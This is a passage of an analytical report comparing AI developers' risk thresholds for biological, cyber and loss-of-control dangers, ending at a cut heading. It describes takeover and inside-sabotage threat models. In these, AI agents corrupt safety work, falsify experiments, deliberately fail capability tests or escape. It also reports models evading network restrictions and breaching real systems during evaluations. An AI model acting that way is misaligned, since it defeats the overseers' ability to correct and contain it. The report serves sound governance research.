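The evidence is mixed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI first treated a system as High for biological risk in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer. It did the same for GPT-5 the following month, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, although it described the biological uplift as modest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI later took the same approach to Astra's cyber capabilities.

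In May 2025, Anthropic began treating its novice threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it. It maintained that position for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, but concluded that neither had crossed its expert threshold. In Mythos Preview's trial, assessors judged no attack plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. Gemini was not necessarily less capable, because Google DeepMind's threshold requires a model to add severe expected harm, which is harder to show than meaningful help to a novice. OpenAI and Anthropic also applied safeguards because they could not show that their models were below the threshold. The same test results could therefore count as crossing the threshold at one company but not at another.

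Caution is easier to justify when safeguards are not too burdensome. For the novice threshold, Anthropic commits to filters that are hard to get around, controlled exemptions for trusted users, ongoing searches for weaknesses and protection against model theft. These measures inconvenience some legitimate biologists, but the company can still sell the model.

The expert threshold would be more demanding. If a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make models secure even against well-funded and well-staffed attackers, but it does not promise to do so alone. Its own, more limited plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

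Once a company decides, as a precaution, to treat every new leading model as having crossed the novice threshold, further tests of novices can do little more than confirm that its existing safeguards are needed or justify relaxing them. Testing whether models help experts create new weapons becomes more important, but the harmonisation paper finds that many evaluations still concentrate on novices.

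### Why there is no numerical minimum

The July 2026 harmonisation paper could not derive a numerical minimum for biological weapons, partly because there is much less data on real attacks than there is for cyberattacks. It had no reliable figures for the number of attempts, the chance that a whole attack succeeds or the harm it would do.

They also lacked a suitable test. Models have almost reached the maximum score on some written tests. They can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it covers only part of an attack. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more, but other organisations can't repeat them. No one has published expert estimates that cover every stage of a biological attack, start from a clear baseline and have support from several companies. A European consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this, with SaferAI responsible for the risk models.

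The paper does describe a possible minimum. As in SaferAI's method, a simulation would combine experts' estimates of how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage. A model would cross the threshold if the increase at the 90th percentile of the simulated results exceeded a level fixed in advance, such as a doubling. The increase would also have to come mainly from the stages that depend on materials and practical skill. Better answers at the planning stage would count for little, because leading models already do well there.

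This rule would prevent a high score on written questions from triggering safeguards that may not be needed. But it assumes that lack of knowledge is not what stops most attackers, which is disputed. If that assumption is wrong, a model could remove the main barrier without crossing the threshold. According to the paper, experts also still dispute parts of the structure, including how easily an attacker could switch from one route to another.

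## Cyberattacks: one capability under three sets of thresholds

Testers can safely let a model attempt a whole cyberattack on a simulated computer network, but they can't safely rehearse a whole biological attack. In 2026, models began to complete these simulated cyberattacks. The consequences differed by developer because each developer's policy describes the danger differently.

### Three policies

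| Policy | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Not stated |
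| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold | – |

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists.

Anthropic's earlier policy described a worrying level of cyber capability but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The February 2026 version dropped the category without settling either. In July, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still treated Anthropic as having no cyber threshold, although its cyber comparison relied on the February text. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts AI-enabled cyberattacks into tiers of risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes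 that the framework does not explicitly link these tiers to thresholds.

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. A model that can break into a well-defended company network by itself in half its attempts would be High under OpenAI's policy, whoever could use it. If only twenty of the developer's own staff had access, the model would add almost no expected harm and could stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. If the developer released it to the public and criminals made 1,000 extra attempts a year, half of which succeeded and did $4 million of damage each, it would add $2 billion of harm a year.

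Conversely, a model that made ordinary fraud slightly more convincing could add billions of dollars of harm without being able to attack a hardened network. Google DeepMind's threshold might miss such a model too, because it covers only "high impact" attacks.

Some other developers have written thresholds that are easier to check. A model crosses Magic's threshold if it makes finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. Meta describes the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Testers could dispute the prices, but they would know which ones to look up. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from Berkeley, criticizes industry thresholds for typically lacking a specific threat model. When the paper compared the developers' policies,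 xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on its models refusing dangerous requests.

### The first complete attacks

The UK AI Security Institute's test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Every model starts with the same access to the network, so the results are comparable, but the test doesn't measure how well a model can gain access on its own. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, models have the most trouble with lateral movement and exfiltration (getting stolen data out).

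| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |

The models could process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, but the average for GPT-4o comes from attempts limited to 10 million. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

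Published counts for the same model can differ. The two completions for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's system card, a report that accompanies a model's release. For Mythos Preview, the institute first reported three completions in ten attempts and later six. With so few attempts, different counts need not conflict unless they describe the same attempts. If GPT-5.5's true completion rate were 20%, ten attempts would produce one completion 27% of the time, two 30% and three 20%. The two results for Mythos Preview could also come from a single underlying rate of about 45%, or the model or the test set-up may have changed in between.

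Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps probably belongs to the earlier result. If six attempts had completed all 32 steps, the other four would have averaged only seven, which would be surprisingly poor for a model that usually finished.

A simulated network lets testers compare models under the same conditions. It does not directly measure success against real companies, though AI agents did break into real systems in 2026.

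The two April models fell under different policies. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards for its release and started a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the 32-step test, and the institute reported that the model had also found a previously unknown software flaw by itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. But it triggered nothing in Anthropic's scaling policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to restrict the model, but outsiders had no earlier promise against which to judge its decision.

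### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, which it declared Critical in September 2026. Help Net Security had reported in August that OpenAI was isolating Astra's test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection and encryption of its weights. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment.

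The 32-step test could not have shown whether Astra met the Critical threshold. Completing it every time would have shown only that a model could take over one corporate network from a fixed starting point, whereas the threshold concerns zero-days in many hardened systems, or new strategies against hardened targets. Developers need harder tests to measure those capabilities, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's verdict without knowing which tests it used.

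Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of Critical. Google DeepMind would still have to decide whether the expected harm from a model like Astra was severe, and its answer could depend on who was allowed to use the model. A regulator can therefore infer little from Astra's Critical rating about how the other two companies would treat a model with the same abilities.

### Which attackers gain, and at which steps

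A threshold based on expected harm requires an estimate of who would use the AI model and what they would gain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes SaferAI's nine cyber risk models, which are the most detailed attempt at such an estimate and cover five levels of attacker.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
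| One to three criminals | About $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| Group of about ten professionals | About $1 million | Flooding a company's servers with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
| Leading state cyber institution | Not specified | Power cuts through a smaller utility; power cuts through a larger utility |
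| Top unit of a leading state | Not specified | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. They included a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They then estimated the risk without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future model that could reliably complete every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench is based on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

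Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase in risk in the study with the AI of October 2025. The explanations generated by the language models that stood in for experts were that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. But neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, so the estimate depends on a guess about how skill at technical puzzles carries over to it.

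Beyond phishing, Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and how much AI helped. In the estimates for the larger utility, current AI helped little with sophisticated exploits, but a model that had mastered the benchmarks helped much more. AI also did not clearly help ransomware groups move from small firms to large ones. More groups attacked small firms, but the number attacking large firms barely changed.

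In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell when attackers used current AI. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall is probably an artefact of how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose the best guess for the damage from an attack is $1 million and the range is $0.5 million to $10 million. The study's formula for such quantities adds the two ends of the range to four times the best guess and divides by six, which gives an average of $2.4 million. If an estimator keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the average falls to $1 million, even though the estimator has not predicted that a typical attack will do less damage.

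The researchers also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. Because the factors are multiplied together, the researchers compared their logarithms, which add up. Suppose AI increases the number of attackers by 50%, attempts per attacker by 10%, the chance of success by 100% and the damage by 20%, making the risk almost four times as high. On this measure, the chance of success accounts for about half of the increase, the number of attackers for 29%, damage for 13% and attempts per attacker for 7%.

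In the real models, the most important factor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts said that extra attempts would require more infrastructure and attract the police. Human experts may not have produced the same finding. Only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, has human estimates of AI uplift, and these came from nine of the 43 specialists invited. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but some of the simulated estimates for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the same bias affected the other eight scenarios, the study understates how much AI increases the volume of attacks.

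Five tactics accounted for most of the change in the chance of success:

- initial access, or getting into the network
- execution, or running malicious code
- privilege escalation, or gaining an administrator's powers
- lateral movement
- impact, the final damage, such as encrypting files

The pattern was uneven, and in some scenarios the estimated chance of gaining initial access fell. For ransomware against small firms, SaferAI estimated that AI would help criminals most with initial access and execution. In the UK institute's test, where AI agents worked alone, the hardest steps were lateral movement and exfiltration. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent that fails at lateral movement could still help a criminal who already knows how to do it.

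The models also leave out any response by defenders and assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's abilities. They are already out of date on Cybench, where the best AI system in the study solved 55% of the tasks, but the top score had risen to about 93% by the time *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* appeared. One of the two conditions for SaferAI's future scenario is therefore close to being met, though AI systems still solve only a few of BountyBench's tasks.

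### From attempts to dollars

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a simpler model to connect the 32-step test to financial harm. For each of ten kinds of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. It then adds up the harm AI would cause in a year.

Economists put the baseline cost of cybercrime, without AI, at about $500 billion a year worldwide (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined three sources: a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on cybersecurity. Their figure includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but most cybercrime goes unreported, so the economists treat that as a lower bound.

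The paper's researchers themselves divided the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack, choosing numbers that would add up to the total. They then assumed how many extra attempts a model like Mythos Preview would cause. For ransomware against large companies, they started with 50,000 attempts a year and added 10%, or 5,000. They took the 60% success rate from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten and assumed that each success would cause $4 million of harm, which gives $12 billion of extra harm a year.

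| Attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals using phishing and common malware | $26.4 billion |
| Fraudsters, and ransomware groups attacking small firms | $23.25 billion |
| Organised groups attacking large companies | $18 billion |
| The most capable attackers, including states | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion |

Only the $18 billion for organised groups depends on the 32-step test. If the model had failed every attempt, the total would still have been about $49.9 billion, because the researchers assumed that AI helps with phishing and simple malware anyway. The same calculation would therefore have shown enormous harm from models released months before the first completion, so it gives almost no reason to set a threshold at that point.

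Using the test result as a real-world success rate is also questionable. When the researchers instead multiplied the chances of success at each step, mostly using SaferAI's figures for ransomware against small firms, they got a success rate of 8.4%. The two estimates differ sevenfold, which the paper acknowledges as an open problem. At 8.4%, the total would be about $52 billion.

The calculation may also be too low, because it counts only the extra attempts. If AI raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing attempts against large companies from 50% to 60%, this would add another $20 billion. The main calculation also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. The paper puts the total at $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancels out half of the added harm from low-skill and small-scale criminals, and at $18.25 billion if it cancels out all of that harm.

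### How release changes the result

The $67.9 billion figure applies to a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The paper adjusts it for other kinds of release using the exposure factors described earlier.

| Release condition | Harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
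| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. Uncertainty in the baseline alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7.4%. Auditors can use the figure as a target, but it doesn't show whether any company's safeguards meet it.

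The gap between public and trusted access is large because the researchers assumed that identity checks keep out nearly all low-skill criminals. They set exposure at 0.1% of the public level for that group and 9% for the most capable states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers. No measurements support these figures. If overall exposure under trusted access were a little over three times as high as they guessed, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. Raising the figure for low-skill criminals to 5% would also push the harm past $1 billion, even if the other estimates stayed the same.

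The inputs vary a great deal in quality:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| $500 billion baseline | Outside research, with a tenfold interval |
| 60% success rate against large companies | Ten attempts on a simulated network |
| Division of the baseline among ten kinds of attack | The researchers' assumption |
| Extra attempts caused by AI | The researchers' assumption |
| Success rates for all other attacks | The researchers' assumption |
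| Exposure under each release condition | The researchers' assumption |

The $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 applies to damage from a single incident, while the paper adds up a year's harm from millions of separate attacks, so the two should be compared with care. In the model, a successful phishing attack costs $10,000, far below the threshold. Only two of the ten kinds of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic compromise of a whole country, average more than $1 billion per success. On the paper's figures, AI would cause one extra success of either kind about every 380 years.

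That number is based on averages, which don't show the worst cases. The paper estimates that a successful attack through a software supplier costs $500 million on average, and its figures imply about one extra success every three years. Some of those attacks could exceed $1 billion, but the calculation doesn't estimate how many would, so it can't show whether public release would create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The paper describes $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference and says that exceeding it does not mean a model has crossed the legal limit.

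The ranking of release conditions is more reliable than the estimated amounts of harm. Public access adds more than $1 billion of harm across the whole baseline interval, even with the common attacks removed from the central estimate. Nobody has published the measurements needed to determine whether trusted access is safe enough.

### A minimum that one success can trigger

The paper proposes a common minimum that doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete the 32-step attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero". The test would allow 100 million tokens per attempt and fix the software and number of attempts in advance. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered the safeguards if this rule had applied in April 2026.

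Higher levels would cover the autonomous discovery of flaws and then autonomous attacks on hardened targets. According to the paper, AI systems have already reached the discovery level for open-source software. It cites a project whose agents found 203 confirmed zero-days. The paper would track discovery separately from complete attacks, because a model can be much better at one than the other. It would also fix the test conditions for discovery, because results from different set-ups are hard to compare. For example, the best published result on CyberGym's full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset in OpenAI's own set-up.

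The researchers use a lower confidence bound, the lowest true rate reasonably compatible with the results, so that the lowest level doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw". For two completions in ten, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The model triggers safeguards if the lower end is above zero.

This precaution doesn't work, because requiring a lower confidence bound above zero is the same as requiring one completion. A model whose true completion rate was zero could never complete the attack, so a single completion always puts the lower bound above zero. The bound is 0.25% for one completion in ten attempts and about 0.0025% for one in 1,000, and both trigger the rule.

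The result then depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100, so a developer that wanted to avoid the threshold would prefer a short test. Even a model that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts. Ten failures are therefore too few to support the paper's listing of models with no completions in ten as having a success rate below 5%.

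One completion may still be a sensible trigger, because it proves that the model can carry out the whole attack under those conditions, and a criminal can try more than once. But a regulator that adopts this rule should say that it is choosing caution, and shouldn't claim that the confidence bound protects against a lucky run.

A regulator that wanted such protection could require the lower bound to exceed a stated rate, such as 5%, which a model would meet by completing at least three of ten attempts. Either of Mythos Preview's published results would have crossed that threshold, but GPT-5.5's two completions would not. The researchers avoided such a figure because somebody would have to justify it.

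The regulator could instead require the developer to show that the model's true success rate is below a limit. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time, the developer would need 29 failures in a row. Under that rule, ten failed attempts would not be enough to clear a model, so developers would have a reason to run more tests.

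## Loss of control and automated AI research: thresholds without an agreed pathway

Experts broadly agree on what a cyberattack consists of, so testers can rehearse one on a simulated network. Experts don't agree on the steps that would lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, isn't harmful in itself, but it could make many other dangers arrive sooner. Developers have set thresholds for it anyway, but most are based on how fast AI is improving and don't specify what would go wrong.

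### Why ordinary threat models fit badly

In a threat model for loss of control, the attacker may be the AI model itself, rather than a person using a model to do harm, as in threat models for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, and one of their defences is to treat the system as an untrusted insider. Intelligence agencies can't say how many such attackers exist or what their goals are, because that depends on how training turned out. The possible attacker is also the system being tested for dangerous capabilities, and it may have a reason to fail those tests deliberately.

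Multiplying the number of potential attackers by the chance that each one attacks can mislead too. Suppose 1,000 criminals each have a 1% chance of attempting an attack. About ten will try, and at least one almost certainly will. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that training gave the model a goal that would lead it to attack. The average is still ten attackers, but probably either all the copies would attack or none would.

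Loss of control also lacks a baseline without AI, so no earlier records can help anyone estimate it.

Finally, the harm could come about by many routes. A very capable system could use whichever route was open, so closing one might barely reduce the danger. Automated research could lead to harm by many routes because it speeds up other risks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, defences against misuse may not keep up with newer models, which may also become harder to understand. The paper doesn't attempt to model the risks from these routes, because automated research on this scale has no precedent.

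### Four pathways and where they part

Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two more pathways that start inside an AI company.

| Pathway | Steps in order | Role of the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | AI improves itself until it far surpasses people; it gains power before anyone can respond; people die or permanently lose control | They conflict with human interests |
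| Sabotage from inside | AI agents do most of a developer's research; staff check less of it; agents corrupt safety work or secretly use the company's computers; a dangerous system develops unnoticed | They conflict with the developer's, unless a rogue employee directs the agents |
| Runaway improvement | AI agents improve AI; each improvement speeds up the next; safeguards and governments fall behind; dangerous capabilities spread through theft or escape | They may be harmless, since people can do the damage |
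| Gradual loss of control | AI becomes good at most work; organisations replace people with it; people lose income and influence; they can't reverse the change | They hardly matter |

The argument for a sudden takeover relies on two claims: that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to seek power. Chin observes that people who make this argument rarely spell out the physical steps, because they regard catastrophe as the default result once such a system exists. He based his own diagram on a fictional scenario in which the system creates biological weapons and builds drones. Supporters can reply that nobody should expect to predict the plan of something much cleverer than they are. But a threat model without steps has no bottleneck, so testers have little idea which capability to look for while the system can still be controlled.

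Gradual loss of control can happen without a hostile AI system. Chin compares it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. The crash followed years in which traders handed their work to algorithms. A capability threshold is a poor defence against this pathway because people want most of the capabilities involved. Chin therefore places most of the safeguards at a later stage, in how society adopts AI and provides for people whose work it takes over.

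On the sabotage pathway, misaligned agents might plant dangerous goals in the data used to train the next model, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behaviour by other AI systems. On the runaway pathway, agents might improve their own underlying algorithms, or generate training data, learn from it and generate better data. Clymer and colleagues call both of these feedback loops speculative. They add that a stolen or escaped system might become dangerous only months or years later, if it kept improving itself.

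Three of the four pathways involve automated AI research, which helps explain why there are thresholds for it. A company that can't test for a takeover can at least ask how much of its research is done by AI, or how fast its models are improving.

### Three attempts to agree

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey, published in 2021, asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios were takeover by one superintelligent system, takeover by many systems that seek influence, a gradual loss of control to systems that pursue easily measured goals, war, and misuse, and respondents could also choose "other". They disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and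 most were very unsure of their own answers. They already worked on the problem, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of the disagreement.

In 2022, DeepMind's alignment team reviewed published threat models and sorted them by what makes a system misaligned and how misalignment leads to catastrophe. A system might become misaligned because flawed feedback rewards bad behaviour, or because correct feedback teaches it a goal that goes wrong in new situations. Catastrophe might then follow because a system seeks power or because many systems interact badly. The team's members largely agreed on a threat model in which both kinds of training failure lead to a system that seeks power. This showed that agreement was possible, although colleagues on one team are more likely to agree than a whole field is.

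Clymer and colleagues narrowed the subject to autonomous AI research. They held a two-day workshop in 2025 for 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. The group broadly agreed on how the risks could arise, two thresholds and four recommendations.

An AI company crosses the first threshold when its agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The group defined this as the point where losing the agents would reduce the company's software research more than losing half its engineers and researchers. For example, a company has crossed the threshold if its software research would fall by 55% without AI agents, but by 40% if it kept the agents and laid off half of those staff. No company will test this directly, but its managers could estimate both losses from staff surveys and the tasks agents complete.

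The second threshold concerns AI agents that can rapidly improve AI until it is capable of catastrophe. Four conditions define it:

- the improvement takes no more than about a year
- it needs less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training
- it needs help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills
- the resulting capabilities could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people

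By the first threshold, developers should understand in detail how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents misusing company computers. By the second, developers should quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, and be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software.

The group called its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so each threshold is meant as a deadline, though Clymer and colleagues allow that AI may never cross the second one. The participants agreed on how harm could happen but not on how likely it was. This is probably why 20 people could reach agreement in two days, while 75 people surveyed about likelihoods did not.

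### Measuring the pace of progress

Developers can avoid the dispute about pathways by acting when AI progress speeds up, whatever the eventual harm might be. Past progress is on record, so it can serve as the missing baseline. The wording below is the most recent version that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares.

| Developer | Pace that crosses the threshold | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the rate expected without significant AI contributions, whether observed or expected | It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling |
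| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Someone has used the model to speed up AI development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The model causes the improvement |

Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress improves models as much as a ninefold increase in scale, a year at the doubled rate would equal an 81-fold increase. Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate of progress. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks.

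Luis Lafuerza, who led this part of the harmonisation paper, looked for a rule that all three companies had implicitly accepted. Twelve months at double speed produce 24 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth, also 12 more than usual. The two thresholds therefore add the same amount of progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit either. The paper proposes a common threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

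But the two thresholds are equal only in how much extra progress they require. Two years at double speed would add 24 months of progress, twice what the common rule requires, without ever triggering that rule. If AI were responsible for the speedup, Anthropic would have crossed its own threshold long before the two years ended.

Applying the rule takes three steps. The analyst first chooses a measure of progress. The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can take in harder ones as models improve. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, was close to its limit by May 2026. Next, the analyst calculates each company's normal rate of progress over a fixed period, because a baseline that kept moving would hide a steady acceleration. The last step is to compare the company's newest leading model with one released at least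 three months earlier:

> (gain in score ÷ time between releases) ÷ normal rate of progress ≥ 5

The paper applies this test to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 134 days earlier, so Anthropic's models were improving at about 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate had been about 16.4 points a year. Progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, well below the fivefold threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

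The baseline comes from only two models, and the paper read the scores off a chart, but one-point errors in each score couldn't raise the result above about 3.4. The bigger difficulty is that 2.7 exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. The increase may still not meet that threshold, because 134 days is a short period and the calculation doesn't show what caused the increase. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

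That finding depends on a judgement about what caused the faster progress. Suppose a company is progressing three times as fast as before. If extra staff and computing power alone would have doubled the rate, AI has multiplied it by 1.5, and the company is below Anthropic's threshold. If they would have raised it by only 50%, AI has doubled it, and the company has reached the threshold. An outsider who sees only benchmark scores can't tell these cases apart. The paper suggests checking whether spending on compute also jumped, but argues that faster progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever the cause, since other risks would also grow faster.

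### Could the alarm come too late?

A rule based on observed progress lags behind the actual pace, because a new model's improvement over the last one happened before the new model could help with research. Progress will probably be even faster by the time the rule applies. At five times the normal pace, models would make 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in the three months needed to confirm the acceleration. If the developer then needed two years to prepare its safeguards, and the pace held, its models would advance by another ten years' worth.

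*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls its rule conservative because the rule triggers only on strong evidence. This makes the rule easier for companies to accept, but incautious about the risk.

The rule also uses release dates, although models can speed up research as soon as employees have them. A company could therefore avoid the threshold by delaying a release. If a new model gained 30 points in 134 days, the company would just about cross the threshold. If it held the model back for another 60 days while its researchers used it, the measured rate would fall to about 3.4 times the trend. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that outside auditors may have to examine models before release.

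Some signs of automated AI research would appear before a measured acceleration. Anthropic's wording covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, but the common rule covers only the observed doubling. OpenAI's framework also treats the threshold as met if an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, a criterion the harmonisation paper leaves out. Clymer and colleagues recommend tracking how much code agents write, how long a human would need for the tasks they complete, and how useful technical staff find them. These signs would produce more false alarms, because agents could write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. A developer could start preparing safeguards when these signs appear, and require the safeguards to be in place by the time it measures the acceleration.

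OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence is another trigger without a pathway. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so it could give an earlier warning than comparing released models. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

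OpenAI based the first limit on monitoring because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Such a test could catch sabotage or escape if they show up in the model's actions or written reasoning. It would do little about gradual loss of control, where people could watch every step and still be unable to reverse it.

### Harm before release

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of several such incidents. In September, a model that OpenAI was training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported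 in August.

These incidents contradicted the assumption in most misuse threat models that harm begins only after a developer releases a model. Under that assumption, tests and safeguards matter most just before release. OpenAI's framework followed this timing except for Critical models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, notes that outside evaluators had also mostly tested models before deployment, through external interfaces, although much of the risk depends on how developers use models internally.

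The assumption also affected the numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimated that internal use would add almost no cybercrime, because it based the estimate on how many human attackers could reach the model. That method is reasonable for misuse, but it gives almost no weight to a model that attacks an outside company during a test.

In 2025, Clymer and colleagues had already pointed out that government institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track the ones companies used internally. By October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had reached a similar view, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

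Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If the term covers any occasion when an AI system exceeds its permissions, loss of control has already happened many times. But the September case doesn't qualify if the term means that people can't regain control, because OpenAI stopped the training. If a threshold used the term without defining it, people could disagree about whether it had been crossed.

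### Reviews at three stages

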